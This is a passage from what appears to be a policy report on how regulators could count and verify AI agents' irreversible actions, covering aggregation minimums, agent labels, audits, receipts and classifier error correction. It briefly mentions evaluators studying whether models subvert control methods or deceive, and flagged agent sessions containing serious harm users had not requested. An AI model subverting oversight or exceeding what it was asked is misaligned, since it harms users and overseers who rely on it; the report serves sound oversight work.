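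Suppose 20 customers build agents to change suppliers' bank details and then pay themselves, and the number of such customers doubles every month. If a cluster must include at least 50 customers to be shown, this one could appear after about six weeks. If it must include 1,000, the goal Willison reported for Clio's clusters in 2024, it would take more than five months. The higher minimums Anthropic has planned since the Imperial College audit would delay the discovery of such a fraud.

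The number of customers is also a poor measure of how widespread an activity is. The bookkeeping firm counts as one API customer, so its agent's behaviour could stay hidden no matter how many businesses it affected. A single attacker with many false accounts, however, could exceed the minimum number of customers.

Minimums don't have to interfere with a count that a regulator has defined in advance. A provider can include the fraudsters' payments in its total of irreversible actions without describing them. But that total wouldn't reveal a small new danger. If the 20 customers' agents made 6,000 fraudulent payments in a quarter, among 60 million tool calls, they would raise the share of calls that are irreversible by 0.01 percentage points. To detect the fraud, a provider would have to look for it specifically.

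Anthropic's enforcement staff can see even small clusters of activity, because their version of Clio has no aggregation minimum. The minimum therefore mainly limits what regulators, researchers and the public can learn, and they have to trust that the provider is checking the small clusters.

Anthropic also withholds some findings for security reasons. During the research pilot, it shared most categories that revealed misuse, but altered or removed those that described how users had got around its safeguards. This affected less than 5 per cent of categories in each study, and Anthropic told the researchers which ones and why. Publishing such methods would help others copy them, but a regulator would have a strong interest in those categories.

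One remedy is to let providers report small clusters to a regulator in confidence when the activity in them suggests serious harm. This would reduce privacy, because a description of what 20 customers are doing is much more likely to identify one of them than a description of what 2,000 are doing. A law could limit the loss of privacy by restricting these reports to a short list of harms, such as fraud or attacks on computer systems, and by forbidding the regulator to ask for names without a court order.

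Providers could also publish the share of tool calls that fell into withheld clusters and the average risk score of those calls. If providers added some random noise, the two numbers would reveal almost nothing about any customer. Regulators could not tell from the numbers what the hidden activity was, but they could ask the provider about it if either number rose suddenly.

A third approach is to monitor the tools that agents can use instead of the people who use them. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, collected 177,436 agent tools that developers had published between November 2024 and February 2026. All used the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to other software. Stein had a model classify whether each tool reads data, analyses it or acts on something, then estimated the tools' popularity from download figures.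 Action tools' estimated share of use rose from 27 to 65 per cent.

This needs no user logs and can give early warning. Somebody published an unofficial tool for controlling Google Calendar in December 2024, months before Anthropic and OpenAI added their own versions. Stein also tracked payment tools in a trial with the UK's financial authorities. But a download does not show that an agent used the tool, and criminals may keep theirs private. Stein also found the strongest growth in general-purpose tools, such as those that let an agent control a browser. The agents in the fraud example could use one of these to change bank details on an ordinary website, without a special payment tool.

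### Linking requests into sessions

Better ways to link API requests into sessions would close one of the largest gaps in what providers can see. Anthropic calls for industry-wide research on how to do this without harming privacy.

A deployer's software usually sends the history of the task with each request, so a provider could try to link requests from the same task by matching each one to the earlier request it repeats. This fails when the software shortens a long history, or when an agent passes part of the task to a second agent with fresh instructions. The provider could link requests more reliably if the deployer created a random number for each session and attached it to every request in that session.

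The provider could then report the share of sessions with at least one irreversible action, so that a long coding job would not outweigh a short payment job. It could also detect dangerous sequences of actions. Changing a supplier's bank details and paying an invoice are each routine, but an agent that does both within a minute deserves attention.

But linked records reveal more about the user. Taken separately, the bookkeeping agent's six calls show that someone opened an invoice and someone paid €4,200. Linked together, they show which firm buys from which supplier, how much it pays and whether it pays on time. Linked records would also be more useful to a thief or an opponent in a lawsuit.

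A provider could reduce this risk by deleting the number when the session ends. During the session, a classifier would keep only a few yes-or-no answers, such as whether the agent had changed bank details or made a payment. The provider would add these answers to its totals at the end. Customers with zero data retention would have to agree to this, since even short notes about a session are stored data.

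With such short-lived numbers, the provider could not tell whether 500 suspicious sessions came from one customer or from 500. It also could not cap each user's contribution, as strong differential privacy requires. A deployer could hide a sequence of requests by giving each one a new number. Session numbers would therefore help providers measure ordinary use much more than they would help them detect deliberate misuse.

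### Labels that identify an agent

A bank could do some of the counting if agents carried the identifying labels that Chan and colleagues proposed. Unlike the provider, the bank can tell whether money really moved, so it would not count tests with fake money. It could also count payments from labeled agents running on any company's model, including models on private servers.

How much privacy this costs depends on what the label contains.

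| Content of the label | What it would let a regulator count | What it would expose |
|---|---|---|
| Only that an agent sent the request | Agent payments at each bank | That this customer uses an agent |
| The model and the product as well | Payments by each provider's and deployer's agents | Which software the customer uses, and possibly the customer, if the product has few users |
| A new random number for each session | Sessions that involve several services | One session's activity, if those services combine their records |
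| A permanent number for each customer's agent | Repeated behaviour by the same agent | The customer's activity across every service the agent visits |

A permanent number would work much like a tracking cookie, the small file that advertisers use to follow people between websites. Maret's bank, her suppliers and a travel site could compare records and build a picture of her business. If the provider could also connect the number to her account, the police could take the number from a payment to a charity and ask the provider whose it was. Even the simplest label could harm customers, because a bank might treat those who let agents handle their accounts as a higher risk.

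Some agents give websites no such signal. AI Agent Index's *Comet*, an entry in a public catalogue of AI agents, records no evidence that Perplexity's browser agent identifies itself to people or to websites. Its requests appear to come from the user's own internet address, and according to outside accounts, it describes itself to websites as Google's Chrome browser does. A shop would therefore struggle to tell Comet's orders from its user's.

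Developers have a reason to leave labels out, because a website that can recognise agents can also block them or charge them more. A law could require large providers to use labels, but it would be hard to enforce against someone running an open-weight model at home. Counts based on labels would therefore give a minimum, and would be most likely to miss agents whose owners had something to hide. False labels are easier to prevent than missing ones, because a provider can attach a digital signature to its labels that others cannot forge.

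For most triggers, a label without a permanent number would be enough. Cryptographers have designed tokens that prove a request comes from a member of an approved group without revealing which member. A bank could use such a token to confirm that a payment came from some registered provider's agent, and count it. The bank could also judge better than the provider whether the payment was still reversible a day later. But it would have no record of the file edits and searches that make up most of an agent's work, so a regulator using its figures would have to set the trigger level as a number of irreversible payments instead of a share of all tool calls.

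## Can outsiders check the figures providers report?

Suppose a provider tells a regulator that 1 per cent of its agents' tool calls last quarter were irreversible, which is well below the invented trigger's level of 2 per cent. Before relying on that number, the regulator would need to confirm four things:

- Definition: what the provider counted as irreversible. It might have left out payments because banks can sometimes recall them.
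- Sample: whether the calls it examined fairly represent the records it drew them from.
- Calculation: whether the classifier labelled those calls correctly and the provider added up the labels correctly.
- Completeness: whether the records included all the traffic that the rule covers.

Completeness is the hardest of these to confirm. Suppose a provider's records contain 50 million tool calls, 1 per cent of them irreversible, but omit a recently acquired payments product that made another 10 million calls, 8 per cent of them irreversible. The true share is nearly 2.2 per cent, which is above the level that triggers a response. An auditor who drew a new sample from the same records and repeated the calculation would still get about 1 per cent.

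### The 2026 research pilot

The most open check so far is Anthropic's pilot with METR and laboratories at Stanford and Oxford. Anthropic (2026) believes that no outside researchers had previously run public, independent studies on an AI company's own usage data. It chose groups that had expertise it lacked and that it already had a relationship with.

Each group wrote its own questions, and Anthropic's staff helped phrase them so that Anthropic Insights could process them. The groups tested their questions on WildChat, the public collection of chats, and revised them. After a legal and privacy review, Anthropic ran the final questions on its own servers. Stanford and Oxford each got results from about 250,000 Claude.ai conversations, and METR got results from about 250,000 Claude Code conversations, all from April and May 2026.

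Under the contracts, Anthropic could review the work for breaches of user privacy, information that would help people break its rules, its own confidential information, and research errors. The groups could publish findings that embarrassed the company. They had about 60 days to analyse their results and send Anthropic a draft. Anthropic says the corrections it requested concerned how the groups described its method.

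Anthropic's staff read every cluster before handing it over, and altered or removed some of them.

| Group | Share of clusters altered or removed | Share of conversations in those clusters |
|---|---|---|
| Stanford | 1.9% | 4.28% |
| Oxford | 3.33% | 3.85% |
| METR | 1.8% | 2.96% |

Anthropic removed all the results for one question from the Oxford figures because it strongly suspected that a badly worded prompt had produced misleading descriptions. Anthropic may well have been right, but Oxford could not read the conversations to check.

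The findings were mostly about how people work with Claude. Stanford found that people set the direction in nearly three-quarters of conversations while Claude assisted. Oxford's early results link Claude's refusals and disagreement to pushback from users, and METR's suggest that newer models save people more time.

The pilot handled definitions well because outsiders decided what to ask. A group that thought Anthropic's definition of a risky action was too narrow could have written a broader one. However, Anthropic warns that if Claude is asked to name a problem in every conversation, it will find one, no matter how minor. A question such as "Which action in this session was irreversible?" would therefore lead to far too high a count of irreversible actions unless "none" was a possible answer.

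The researchers could check the calculation only on WildChat, where they could compare Claude's answers with the text of the conversations. They saw only cluster descriptions and counts for Claude users' data, because the tool hides the conversations from all researchers. The rehearsal on WildChat was an imperfect substitute because WildChat contains more casual and creative use than Claude's traffic does, and some questions that had worked on it gave misleading categories in the real study.

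Anthropic has published the clusters, so anyone can repeat the analysis that starts from them. Repeating the clustering itself is harder, even for Anthropic, because two runs on the same conversations produce different clusters. The company recommends fixed categories for measuring how common something is, and a trigger would use those anyway. It also warns that its published accuracy figures come from questions about a conversation's topic and do not apply to questions that require Claude to judge behaviour. Deciding whether an action can be undone also requires judgement, so a regulator would need a separate error rate for it.

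METR partly checked Claude's judgement without reading anyone's conversations. Its study relied on Claude's guesses of how long a task would have taken without AI, so METR compared such guesses with known completion times from an earlier study of software developers and found that the two were correlated. This is encouraging but limited evidence, since doubling every guess would leave the correlation unchanged. A regulator could test an irreversibility classifier more strictly by giving it several thousand recorded sessions with known outcomes and counting its mistakes.

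The groups had to trust Anthropic on the sample and completeness. The company drew the conversations itself and left out all Team, Enterprise and API customers. The Claude Code sample included only consumers who had agreed to let Anthropic use their data to improve its models. Anthropic disclosed all this, and the exclusions don't undermine the three studies, but they mean the pilot could not have checked a figure that included the bookkeeping agent's payments.

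The process would also be slow for a quarterly trigger. The partnerships began in February and Anthropic published the results in August. Anthropic described the pilot as resource-intensive and has not decided how far it can expand it.

### Evaluators who work inside the companies

An outsider with access to a provider's systems could check far more than the pilot's researchers could. Such an outsider could read the classifier's instructions, draw a new sample, rerun the count and ask engineers whether any product was missing. Since October 2026, companies have begun to give outsiders some of this access, but for other purposes.

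Anthropic has given six METR staff company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as its own risk assessment teams, according to Sizov's October 2026 report for InternetUA. Anthropic compares them to the inspectors whom regulators place in large banks. The comparison is generous because METR, unlike a bank inspector, is there at the company's invitation rather than by law.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says METR will publish the results of its risk assessments, and names SecureBio and Accenture as other evaluators. The announcement does not commit any of them to checking figures on customers' use, though METR might see such figures if they bore on a risk it was assessing.

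OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations in November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* says they cover model alignment, safeguards and monitoring systems. The company says the first assessments focus on models "during training and internal use" (quoted in Mowshowitz, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, 2026).

The individual agreements do not cover counting what customers' agents do. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes six people spending four months studying whether models try to subvert the methods that keep them under control. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's internal tests for behaviour such as deception. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Goodfire will study what happens inside models during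 training.

The limits on assessors' access would matter if OpenAI later added usage figures. Only two of the four organisations appear to be allowed to talk to employees, and none can read the company's internal Slack messages, according to Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). If an employee OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. An engineer may be the only person who could reveal that one product's traffic isn't counted, but would have good reason not to if OpenAI had to be involved. OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to talk to other employees and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

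Companies also pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement from September 2026. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that six companies had agreed to hire auditors by 31 December, and that minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. Internal controls are the procedures that keep a company's records reliable, so the standards could sensibly cover usage figures, but nothing published by early December appears to require this. Mowshowitz writes that OpenAI presents its four assessments as fulfilling its commitments under the accord. If the White House accepts this, a company could meet its commitments without anyone checking its usage figures.

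Even a reviewer with limited access can find mistakes. METR (2026) reviewed part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, which relied on an internal survey about model use, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as negative. METR also criticised the survey's small sample and wording, and concluded that the results provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. It still agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, because of other evidence.

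Evaluators usually know more than they can publish. When METR assessed how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, the company redacted more than half of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose that Anthropic had made redactions. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed the risks from agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally. It states that, apart from exceptions noted in the text, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions.

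Secrecy of this kind would matter less for a check on a usage figure. Readers of a risk assessment need the evidence to decide whether they agree with it, but an evaluator could confirm that a reported 1 per cent was correct to within 0.2 percentage points without publishing any records. The terms would still need careful wording, because Anthropic can require METR to redact customer data, and a company could read a similar clause broadly and apply it to totals as well as customers' names.

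### Surveys, public traces and revenue

A regulator could collect some evidence about agent use without providers' permission, because it comes from outside their systems. This evidence is too coarse to confirm that 1 per cent of tool calls were irreversible, and is mainly useful for suggesting that a provider has left something out.

| Evidence | Omission it might reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
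| Business and household surveys | Agents running on private servers or small providers' models | The number of actions, which few people could count |
| Public code repositories | Growth in coding agents that a provider has not reported | Private code, and work that nobody has labelled as an agent's |
| Registries of agent tools | A new kind of action, such as payments | Whether anyone used a tool after downloading it |
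| Web traffic | A consumer product with far more visitors than its owner reports | API traffic, and browser agents that look like people |
| Revenue | A total volume of use that is much too low | What the agents did |

Survey results are very sensitive to definitions. The US Census Bureau regularly asks businesses whether they use AI. When it broadened the question in late 2025 from use in producing goods and services to use in any business function, the share of firms answering yes rose by more than half, though most of the firms behind the increase had presumably not changed how they used AI.

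Surveys and provider data can also seem to conflict when both are right. OpenAI reported that business use of Codex among legal staff had grown 108-fold since February 2026. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a Federal Reserve staff paper, found that adoption was growing rapidly but that most US firms used AI little or not at all. These findings are compatible because OpenAI was measuring growth among its own customers, whose legal staff had barely used Codex before.

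Public code repositories provide more direct evidence. Claude Code normally adds a line to each commit (a saved set of changes) naming Claude as a co-author, so outsiders can search for these commits. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, estimated in early 2026 that Claude Code wrote about 4 per cent of public commits on GitHub. If that share doubled while Anthropic reported flat use, a regulator would have reason to ask why. But users can turn off the co-author line, and companies keep most of their code private.

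Repositories can also help outsiders check a definition. A regulator could run a provider's classifier on the public coding sessions in *AgentLogs* and have people check the labels, without seeing any customer's private records. The result would apply only to coding, and public sessions probably contain few examples of other activities, such as payments to timber suppliers.

Tool registries and provider data both show that agents do more software work than anything else, but they differ on how much. In the UK AI Security Institute's study of agent tools, Stein found that software development accounted for 67 per cent of the tools and 90 per cent of downloads. Anthropic put software engineering at nearly 50 per cent of API tool calls. The 90 and 50 per cent figures could both be right, because programmers can download a tool repeatedly without using it, and automated systems can download it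 every time they test a program.

Independent sources can also conflict. Carollo and colleagues cite a March 2026 poll in which fewer than 6 per cent of consumers who used AI used open-source models. Data from the payments company Ramp showed that less than 6 per cent of the businesses it covered used the platforms associated with such models. However, OpenRouter and Vercel, which route requests from software to many models, recently recorded large gains in open models' market share. Carollo and colleagues note that these services tend to attract sophisticated customers who use AI intensively.

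The share of users and the share of requests can easily differ this much. If 6 businesses in 100 use open models and each sends ten times as many requests as any of the others, open models handle 39 per cent of the requests. For a trigger based on actions, the poll would make the traffic missing from large providers' figures look trivial, while the routing data would probably exaggerate it.

Revenue is the most promising cross-check on volume, because accountants already audit it and a company that understates it to a regulator must explain the difference to its investors. Suppose a provider reports 60 million tool calls in a quarter. If each call involves about 20,000 tokens and customers pay an average of $3 per million tokens, the provider should have earned about $3.6 million from those calls. If its accounts show $9 million from API customers, the regulator should ask about the other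 $5.4 million. It might have come from ordinary chatbots built on the API, or from an agent product the provider left out of its count.

The method is less useful for subscriptions, because a customer who pays a fixed monthly price may make ten tool calls or ten thousand. Discounts also complicate it. An auditor with access to the bills could check the figures much more reliably by matching the bills with the records for each product.

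### Zalando's dispute over its user count

Zalando, a German online fashion retailer, went to court over a figure it had supplied itself, in a case about the Digital Services Act's threshold of 45 million monthly users in the EU. Zalando sells its own goods and lets other sellers offer theirs through its Partner Programme. The Act's rules for platforms concern information supplied by others, so only the Partner Programme makes Zalando a platform.

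More than 83 million people a month used Zalando's website. The company argued that only about 30 million should count, a figure it calculated by multiplying the total by third-party sellers' share of the site's sales by value. The European Commission counted all 83 million and designated Zalando a very large online platform in April 2023.

In *Zalando v Commission* (2025), the EU's General Court ruled that the Commission was entitled to treat all of Zalando's visitors as having seen other sellers' information, because Zalando could not tell which of them had. The court also rejected Zalando's argument that the rule was too vague. Zalando said it would appeal.

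The two sides disagreed about the definition, not the sample or the arithmetic. The Commission won without inspecting anyone's browsing history, because the company had the burden of separating the two groups.

A rule on agents could use the same principle. If a provider could not tell whether a payment was reversible, the rule would count it as irreversible. Providers would then have a reason to improve vague classifiers. But the principle also rewards companies for collecting more data. Zalando might have had a better case if it had tracked what each visitor looked at, although the Act states that it does not require platforms to track individuals.

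Other disputes were about the number itself. Pornhub declared 33 million monthly EU users in 2023, which was below the threshold. The Commission investigated and designated it anyway that December, and Pornhub's owner said the Commission had miscalculated. The Act lets the Commission use "any other information available" in these decisions, so it isn't bound by a company's own declaration. A law on agents would need a similar clause before a regulator could act on evidence from revenue or public code.

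The form of the counting rules can also decide a case. In September 2025, the General Court annulled the Commission's decisions on Meta's and TikTok's supervisory fees because the Commission had set out its method of counting users in the wrong kind of legal act. The court temporarily kept the decisions in effect so the Commission could correct the mistake. A regulator that defined an irreversible action only while enforcing the rule could lose in the same way, even if the definition was sensible.

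A more basic problem is that a legally correct user count may leave out agents. The Act's preamble allows platforms to exclude automated users such as bots if they can do so without further tracking. This makes sense when the aim is to protect people from harmful content.

### What secure hardware could prove

Secure hardware could allow some of these checks without giving anyone access to the logs. Attestation would prove that the provider had run the published counting program. If that program included the classifier and its instructions, attestation would also confirm that the provider had applied the agreed definition. The program could choose the sample at random, which would prevent the provider from selecting favourable calls.

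The proof shows which program ran, but not whether its labels were right. A classifier that mistakes 1 per cent of ordinary file edits for deletions makes the same mistakes inside secure hardware. The regulator would still have to measure the classifier's error rate on sessions with known outcomes.

Missing records remain the harder problem. In the earlier example, the provider could send the program the 50 million calls from its main products and leave out the 10 million from the payments product. The hardware would then correctly certify a result of 1 per cent for the calls the program received.

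Receipts could make such omissions riskier. For each request it answered, the provider would send the deployer a signed receipt and add a hash of the record to a public log that nobody could secretly alter. A hash is a short code computed from the record, and it changes completely if even one character of the record changes. Adding a random number to each record before hashing it would stop outsiders from confirming guesses about its contents. The counting program would accept only a set of records that matched the whole log, and deployers could check that the log included their own receipts. Some cryptocurrency exchanges use a similar method to let customers confirm that their balances are included in the exchange's stated total.

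If a provider left out 1 per cent of its records at random, deployers checking 300 random receipts would have about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one with no matching record. But a dishonest provider would choose which records to omit. It could omit those of deployers who never check, or who want a low figure because a response would require them to get a person's approval for payments. It could also issue no receipts for one product.

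A regulator could reduce that danger by posing as a customer. It would open ordinary accounts on each of the provider's products, send a known number of requests, and look for them in the log. This would probably expose a product missing from the log if the regulator knew the product existed and the provider did not recognise the accounts.

Providers could also distort the figures by adding records. Suppose 500,000 of a provider's 20 million tool calls are irreversible, which is 2.5 per cent. If the provider has its own agents make another 10 million harmless calls, the share falls to less than 1.7 per cent, and every customer's receipt is still in the log. The regulator could catch this by requiring each counted call to match a customer's bill, or avoid the problem by basing the trigger on the number of irreversible calls instead of their share.

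A more ambitious design would run the AI model inside the secure hardware with the counter, so that no answer could leave without adding to the count. Customers of that system could be confident that it had counted all their requests. The regulator could be less confident about the provider's total, because the company that trained a model can normally run a copy on ordinary machines, and a certificate from the secure hardware cannot rule that out.

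A regulator would need conventional auditors to look for those other machines. The auditors could compare the products that earn money with the products that feed the counter, and the computing power the provider pays for with the traffic it reports. They would also need to talk to engineers in private, which OpenAI's current assessors cannot freely do.

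## Would a threshold on these figures be crossed at the right time?

Even if a provider counts honestly and omits nothing, its reported share of irreversible tool calls could cross the 2 per cent level at the wrong time. An AI model classifies which calls are irreversible, and it makes mistakes. The share can also move because a product or its users have changed, without the agents becoming more dangerous.

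### Why Anthropic recommends fixed categories

A trigger could call for a response when a cluster produced by Anthropic Insights, such as one about payments, reaches a certain size. In its guidance for outside researchers, Anthropic prefers fixed categories for this purpose, with clusters to show what each category contains.

Clusters change from run to run, so a payments cluster with 1.2 per cent of conversations might be split in the next run into one about supplier invoices with 0.7 per cent and one about refunds with 0.5 per cent. Each conversation also goes into only one cluster, although roughly 10 per cent of Claude.ai conversations cover several topics. An agent's session may be even harder to assign to a single cluster, since paying one invoice involves a search, a payment and an email.

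The names of clusters can mislead too. Claude's instructions for writing them slightly favour names that clearly describe harmful behaviour. This helps staff find misuse, but ordinary legal guidance can end up under "uncredentialed legal advice". A name also tends to reflect the most worrying conversations in the cluster. About 3 per cent of conversations do not clearly match their cluster's description, which is nearly four times the share of tool calls that Anthropic estimated to be irreversible. Even the 3 per cent figure applies only to questions about topics.

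Forcing Claude to answer can also produce absurd categories. If asked for every user's attitude towards running, it might classify someone who wants book recommendations as disliking running, because people usually read sitting down. Besides allowing "none" as an answer, Anthropic suggests first selecting the relevant conversations with a separate classifier.

With fixed categories, Claude answers the same question from the same options every quarter, for example whether an action is irreversible, reversible or impossible to judge. Claude will still make mistakes, but a person can count them by labeling the same calls under the same rule.

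### How a 1 per cent error rate changes the date

Suppose 0.8 per cent of tool calls are irreversible, and a classifier catches 90 per cent of those but wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest (these error rates are invented for illustration). In 100,000 calls, it would flag 720 of the 800 irreversible ones and 992 of the 99,200 reversible ones. The provider would report 1,712 irreversible calls, or 1.7 per cent, and more than half of them would be false alarms.

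Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, give the general formula. They run a system at Pinterest that estimates each day how often users see content that breaks the site's rules. If θ is the true share, r is the proportion of true cases that the classifier catches and f is the proportion of other cases that it wrongly flags, then

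reported share = rθ + f(1 − θ)

When θ is small, nearly everything is in the second group, so f matters much more than r. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes the same difficulty in estimating how many users show signs of a mental health crisis. OpenAI accepts some false alarms to miss fewer real cases, and warns that later figures may not be comparable with earlier ones.

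False alarms also make the reported share grow by a smaller factor than the true share. For the reported share to double from 1.7 to 3.4 per cent, the true share would have to grow about 3.4-fold, from 0.8 to 2.7 per cent.

The next table shows when the measured share would first reach 2 per cent with different classifiers if the true share started at 0.8 per cent and doubled every year.

| Classifier | Reported share at the start | True share when the report reaches 2% | Time until then |
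|---|---|---|---|
| Makes no mistakes | 0.8% | 2.0% | 16 months |
| Catches 90%, wrongly flags 1% | 1.7% | 1.1% | 6 months |
| Catches 90%, wrongly flags 0.1% | 0.8% | 2.1% | 17 months |
| Catches 50%, wrongly flags none | 0.4% | 4.0% | 28 months |

Collecting more data would not make the reported share much more accurate. In a sample of a million calls, chance usually moves the share by less than 0.03 percentage points, while the classifier's mistakes add 0.9 points. A sample of 100 million would reduce the variation from chance, but the classifier's mistakes would still add 0.9 points.

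A regulator could correct for a constant error. This classifier reports 2.8 per cent when the true figure is 2 per cent, so a regulator that wanted to act at 2 per cent could set the threshold at 2.8. To do this, it would have to know the classifier's error rates, and they would have to stay the same.

### Correcting the figure by hand

If the provider knows r and f, it can turn the formula round:

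true share = (reported share − f) / (r − f)

In the example, (0.01712 − 0.01) / (0.90 − 0.01) gives 0.008, the correct 0.8 per cent. Statisticians call this formula the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper on medical screening tests. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for AI classifiers.

To learn r and f, people have to label some of the calls by hand. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that once the classifier has labelled enough data, the remaining uncertainty depends entirely on the hand-labelled sample. By the paper's formula, hand-labelling 1,000 random calls would give a range of about 0.1 to 1.5 per cent for the true share in the example. Hand-labelling 10,000 would narrow the range to about 0.6 to 1.0 per cent.

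The provider could get a slightly narrower range than that by using only the 10,000 hand labels. The classifier is more useful for choosing which calls people should read. If reviewers checked 2,000 flagged calls and 8,000 unflagged ones, they could estimate the true share to within about 0.07 percentage points. *Counting the Uncounted* (2026), a study of police crash reports, used a similar approach and drew extra cases from those its model could not clearly classify. It also warns that when only about one case in a thousand is real, the corrected count is meaningless unless the classifier is nearly perfect.

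Small samples can leave estimates imprecise even after correction. *Using Fine-Tuned LLMs to Identify Indicators of Vulnerability* (2026) applied human corrections to an AI model's labels for 2,977 UK police incident logs. The correction lowered every estimate, but the ranges for the rarer kinds of vulnerability remained wide.

The main drawback of hand-checking is the loss of privacy. Someone has to read those 10,000 calls, and often much of the session around them, because an earlier message may show whether a payment can be recalled. Anthropic designed Clio to avoid this kind of reading, and for its February 2026 study could check Claude's labels only against internal data.

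*Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) points out that a correction assumes the checked sample resembles the data it corrects, and that enlarging the sample does not remove this assumption. If a provider used volunteers' sessions, or had its own staff act out typical tasks, the sample might not resemble real usage. If most volunteers were programmers, for example, the classifier's error rate on their file edits would be a poor guide to its error rate on timber payments. For a provider with 60 million calls a quarter, letting a few approved reviewers read 10,000 chosen at random seems justified when the resulting figure can trigger legal duties.

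Reviewers also disagree. When OpenAI had clinicians judge ChatGPT's answers in difficult mental health conversations, the clinicians agreed with each other only 71 to 77 per cent of the time. Irreversibility is probably easier to judge, but two reviewers could still disagree about whether sending an email is irreversible when a second email might correct it. The regulator would have to settle such cases in a written definition.

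A provider could also reduce false alarms before anyone reads anything, by using an ordinary program to rule out calls that only read a file or search the web. If the program safely excluded 90 per cent of all calls, the same classifier would report just over 0.8 per cent. In practice the remaining calls would be harder to judge, so the classifier would probably make more mistakes on them. The program also could not exclude command-line calls by name, since a command can do almost anything.

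### When the figure moves and the risk does not

Error rates change whenever the provider replaces the classifier. In the example, a rise in the false-alarm rate from 1 to just 1.3 per cent would push the reported share past 2 per cent. A better classifier can cause a bigger problem by hiding a real change. If the true share doubled to 1.6 per cent while a new classifier cut the false-alarm rate to 0.3 per cent, the provider would still report 1.7 per cent.

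Dobi and colleagues keep the same version of their model when they can, test updates on expert-labelled examples, and periodically relabel old content. A provider that deletes its logs cannot relabel them, but it could run the old and new classifiers side by side for a quarter and report both results.

Changing a product's default settings can also change a figure. Claude Code used to ask users to approve each action by default. Since 14 August 2026, new sessions on most non-enterprise plans have started in "auto mode", in which a classifier checks each action and blocks those it flags as too risky. If a trigger measured the share of actions that a person had approved, this change would look like a sudden loss of oversight.

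Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports evidence that safety improved. In an experiment, 1,053 paid testers each saw one dangerous command. 13.6 per cent rejected it, while auto mode blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode.

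The testers may have been less careful than usual because they were not working on their own code, and people who chose auto mode may have been doing different work. But the gap in the experiment is large enough that a regulator who assumed that less human approval means more danger could easily be wrong. The rule would also have to state whether an action counts if the agent requests it but auto mode blocks it.

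New users can change the overall share of irreversible calls even if existing users behave as before. Suppose a provider handles 50 million coding calls, of which 0.5 per cent are irreversible, and 10 million finance calls, of which 5 per cent are irreversible. The overall share is 1.25 per cent. If new programmers double the coding traffic, the share falls to 0.9 per cent, although the finance agents make as many payments as before and the total number of irreversible actions rises by a third. Separate figures for each kind of work would reveal this.

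Developers can also change these figures by splitting one agent into several. In the invoice session, two of the bookkeeping agent's six calls (33 per cent) are irreversible. Suppose its developer replaces it with a coordinator and three helpers, which move the same €4,200 but also send each other six messages. Those messages bring the session to 12 calls, so the irreversible share falls to 17 per cent, while the count of active agents rises from one to four.

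### How companies could game the figure

A company that knows the threshold can try to stay below it. User counts declared under the EU's Digital Services Act, which sets a threshold of 45 million, give some reason for concern. Telegram declared just over 38 million EU users in early 2023 and 41 million a year later, according to Cyprus Mail's *EU in touch with Telegram as it nears criterion* (2024). Access Now's *VLOPs or flops* (2023) calculated that the app had at least 135 million in 2021, and also questioned the figures from Discord and the clothing marketplace Vinted. Access Now is a campaign group, and its estimates may not measure monthly use in the same way as the companies' figures, so they would justify an inquiry but do not prove under-reporting.

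The invented trigger would give companies several ways to stay below its level:

- It requires two consecutive quarters above 2 per cent, so a provider that reported 2.4, 1.9, 2.4 and 1.9 per cent would never set it off. Using a yearly average would prevent this.
- It counts tool calls, so an agent could run one script that pays 100 suppliers and add only one to the total. Counting payments would prevent this.
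- It counts only actions that nobody can undo within a day, so a deployer could have its agent schedule every payment for 25 hours later.

The delay might make people safer, because the furniture maker would have a day to notice a mistake. But if nobody looked at the queue, the provider's figure would improve without making anyone safer.

A competitor could try to push a provider over the threshold. If the provider reported 1.7 per cent of 60 million calls, about 200,000 additional irreversible calls would raise its share to 2 per cent. At six cents a call, that would cost about $12,000 a quarter. This would be easier than planting conversations in a research study, because the trigger's definition and reporting periods would be public. Random sampling would not dilute the attack, because the planted calls would appear in the sample in proportion to their share of all calls. The provider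 would at least have a strong reason to look for the accounts responsible.

### Shares, counts and extremes

No indicator avoids all these problems.

| Indicator | What it is good for | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Share of calls that are irreversible | Comparing providers of different sizes | It falls when harmless traffic grows |
| Number of irreversible calls | Tracking total exposure | It rises as the provider grows, and so do false alarms |
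| Share of sessions with an irreversible call | Estimating how many tasks carry the risk | Long sessions accumulate false alarms |
| Longest turns or largest payments | Spotting the most ambitious use early | A few customers or a faster model can change it |

A small share of users can be a large number of people. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Euronews (2025) put the number of weekly users at about 700 million, so that share represents roughly a million people.

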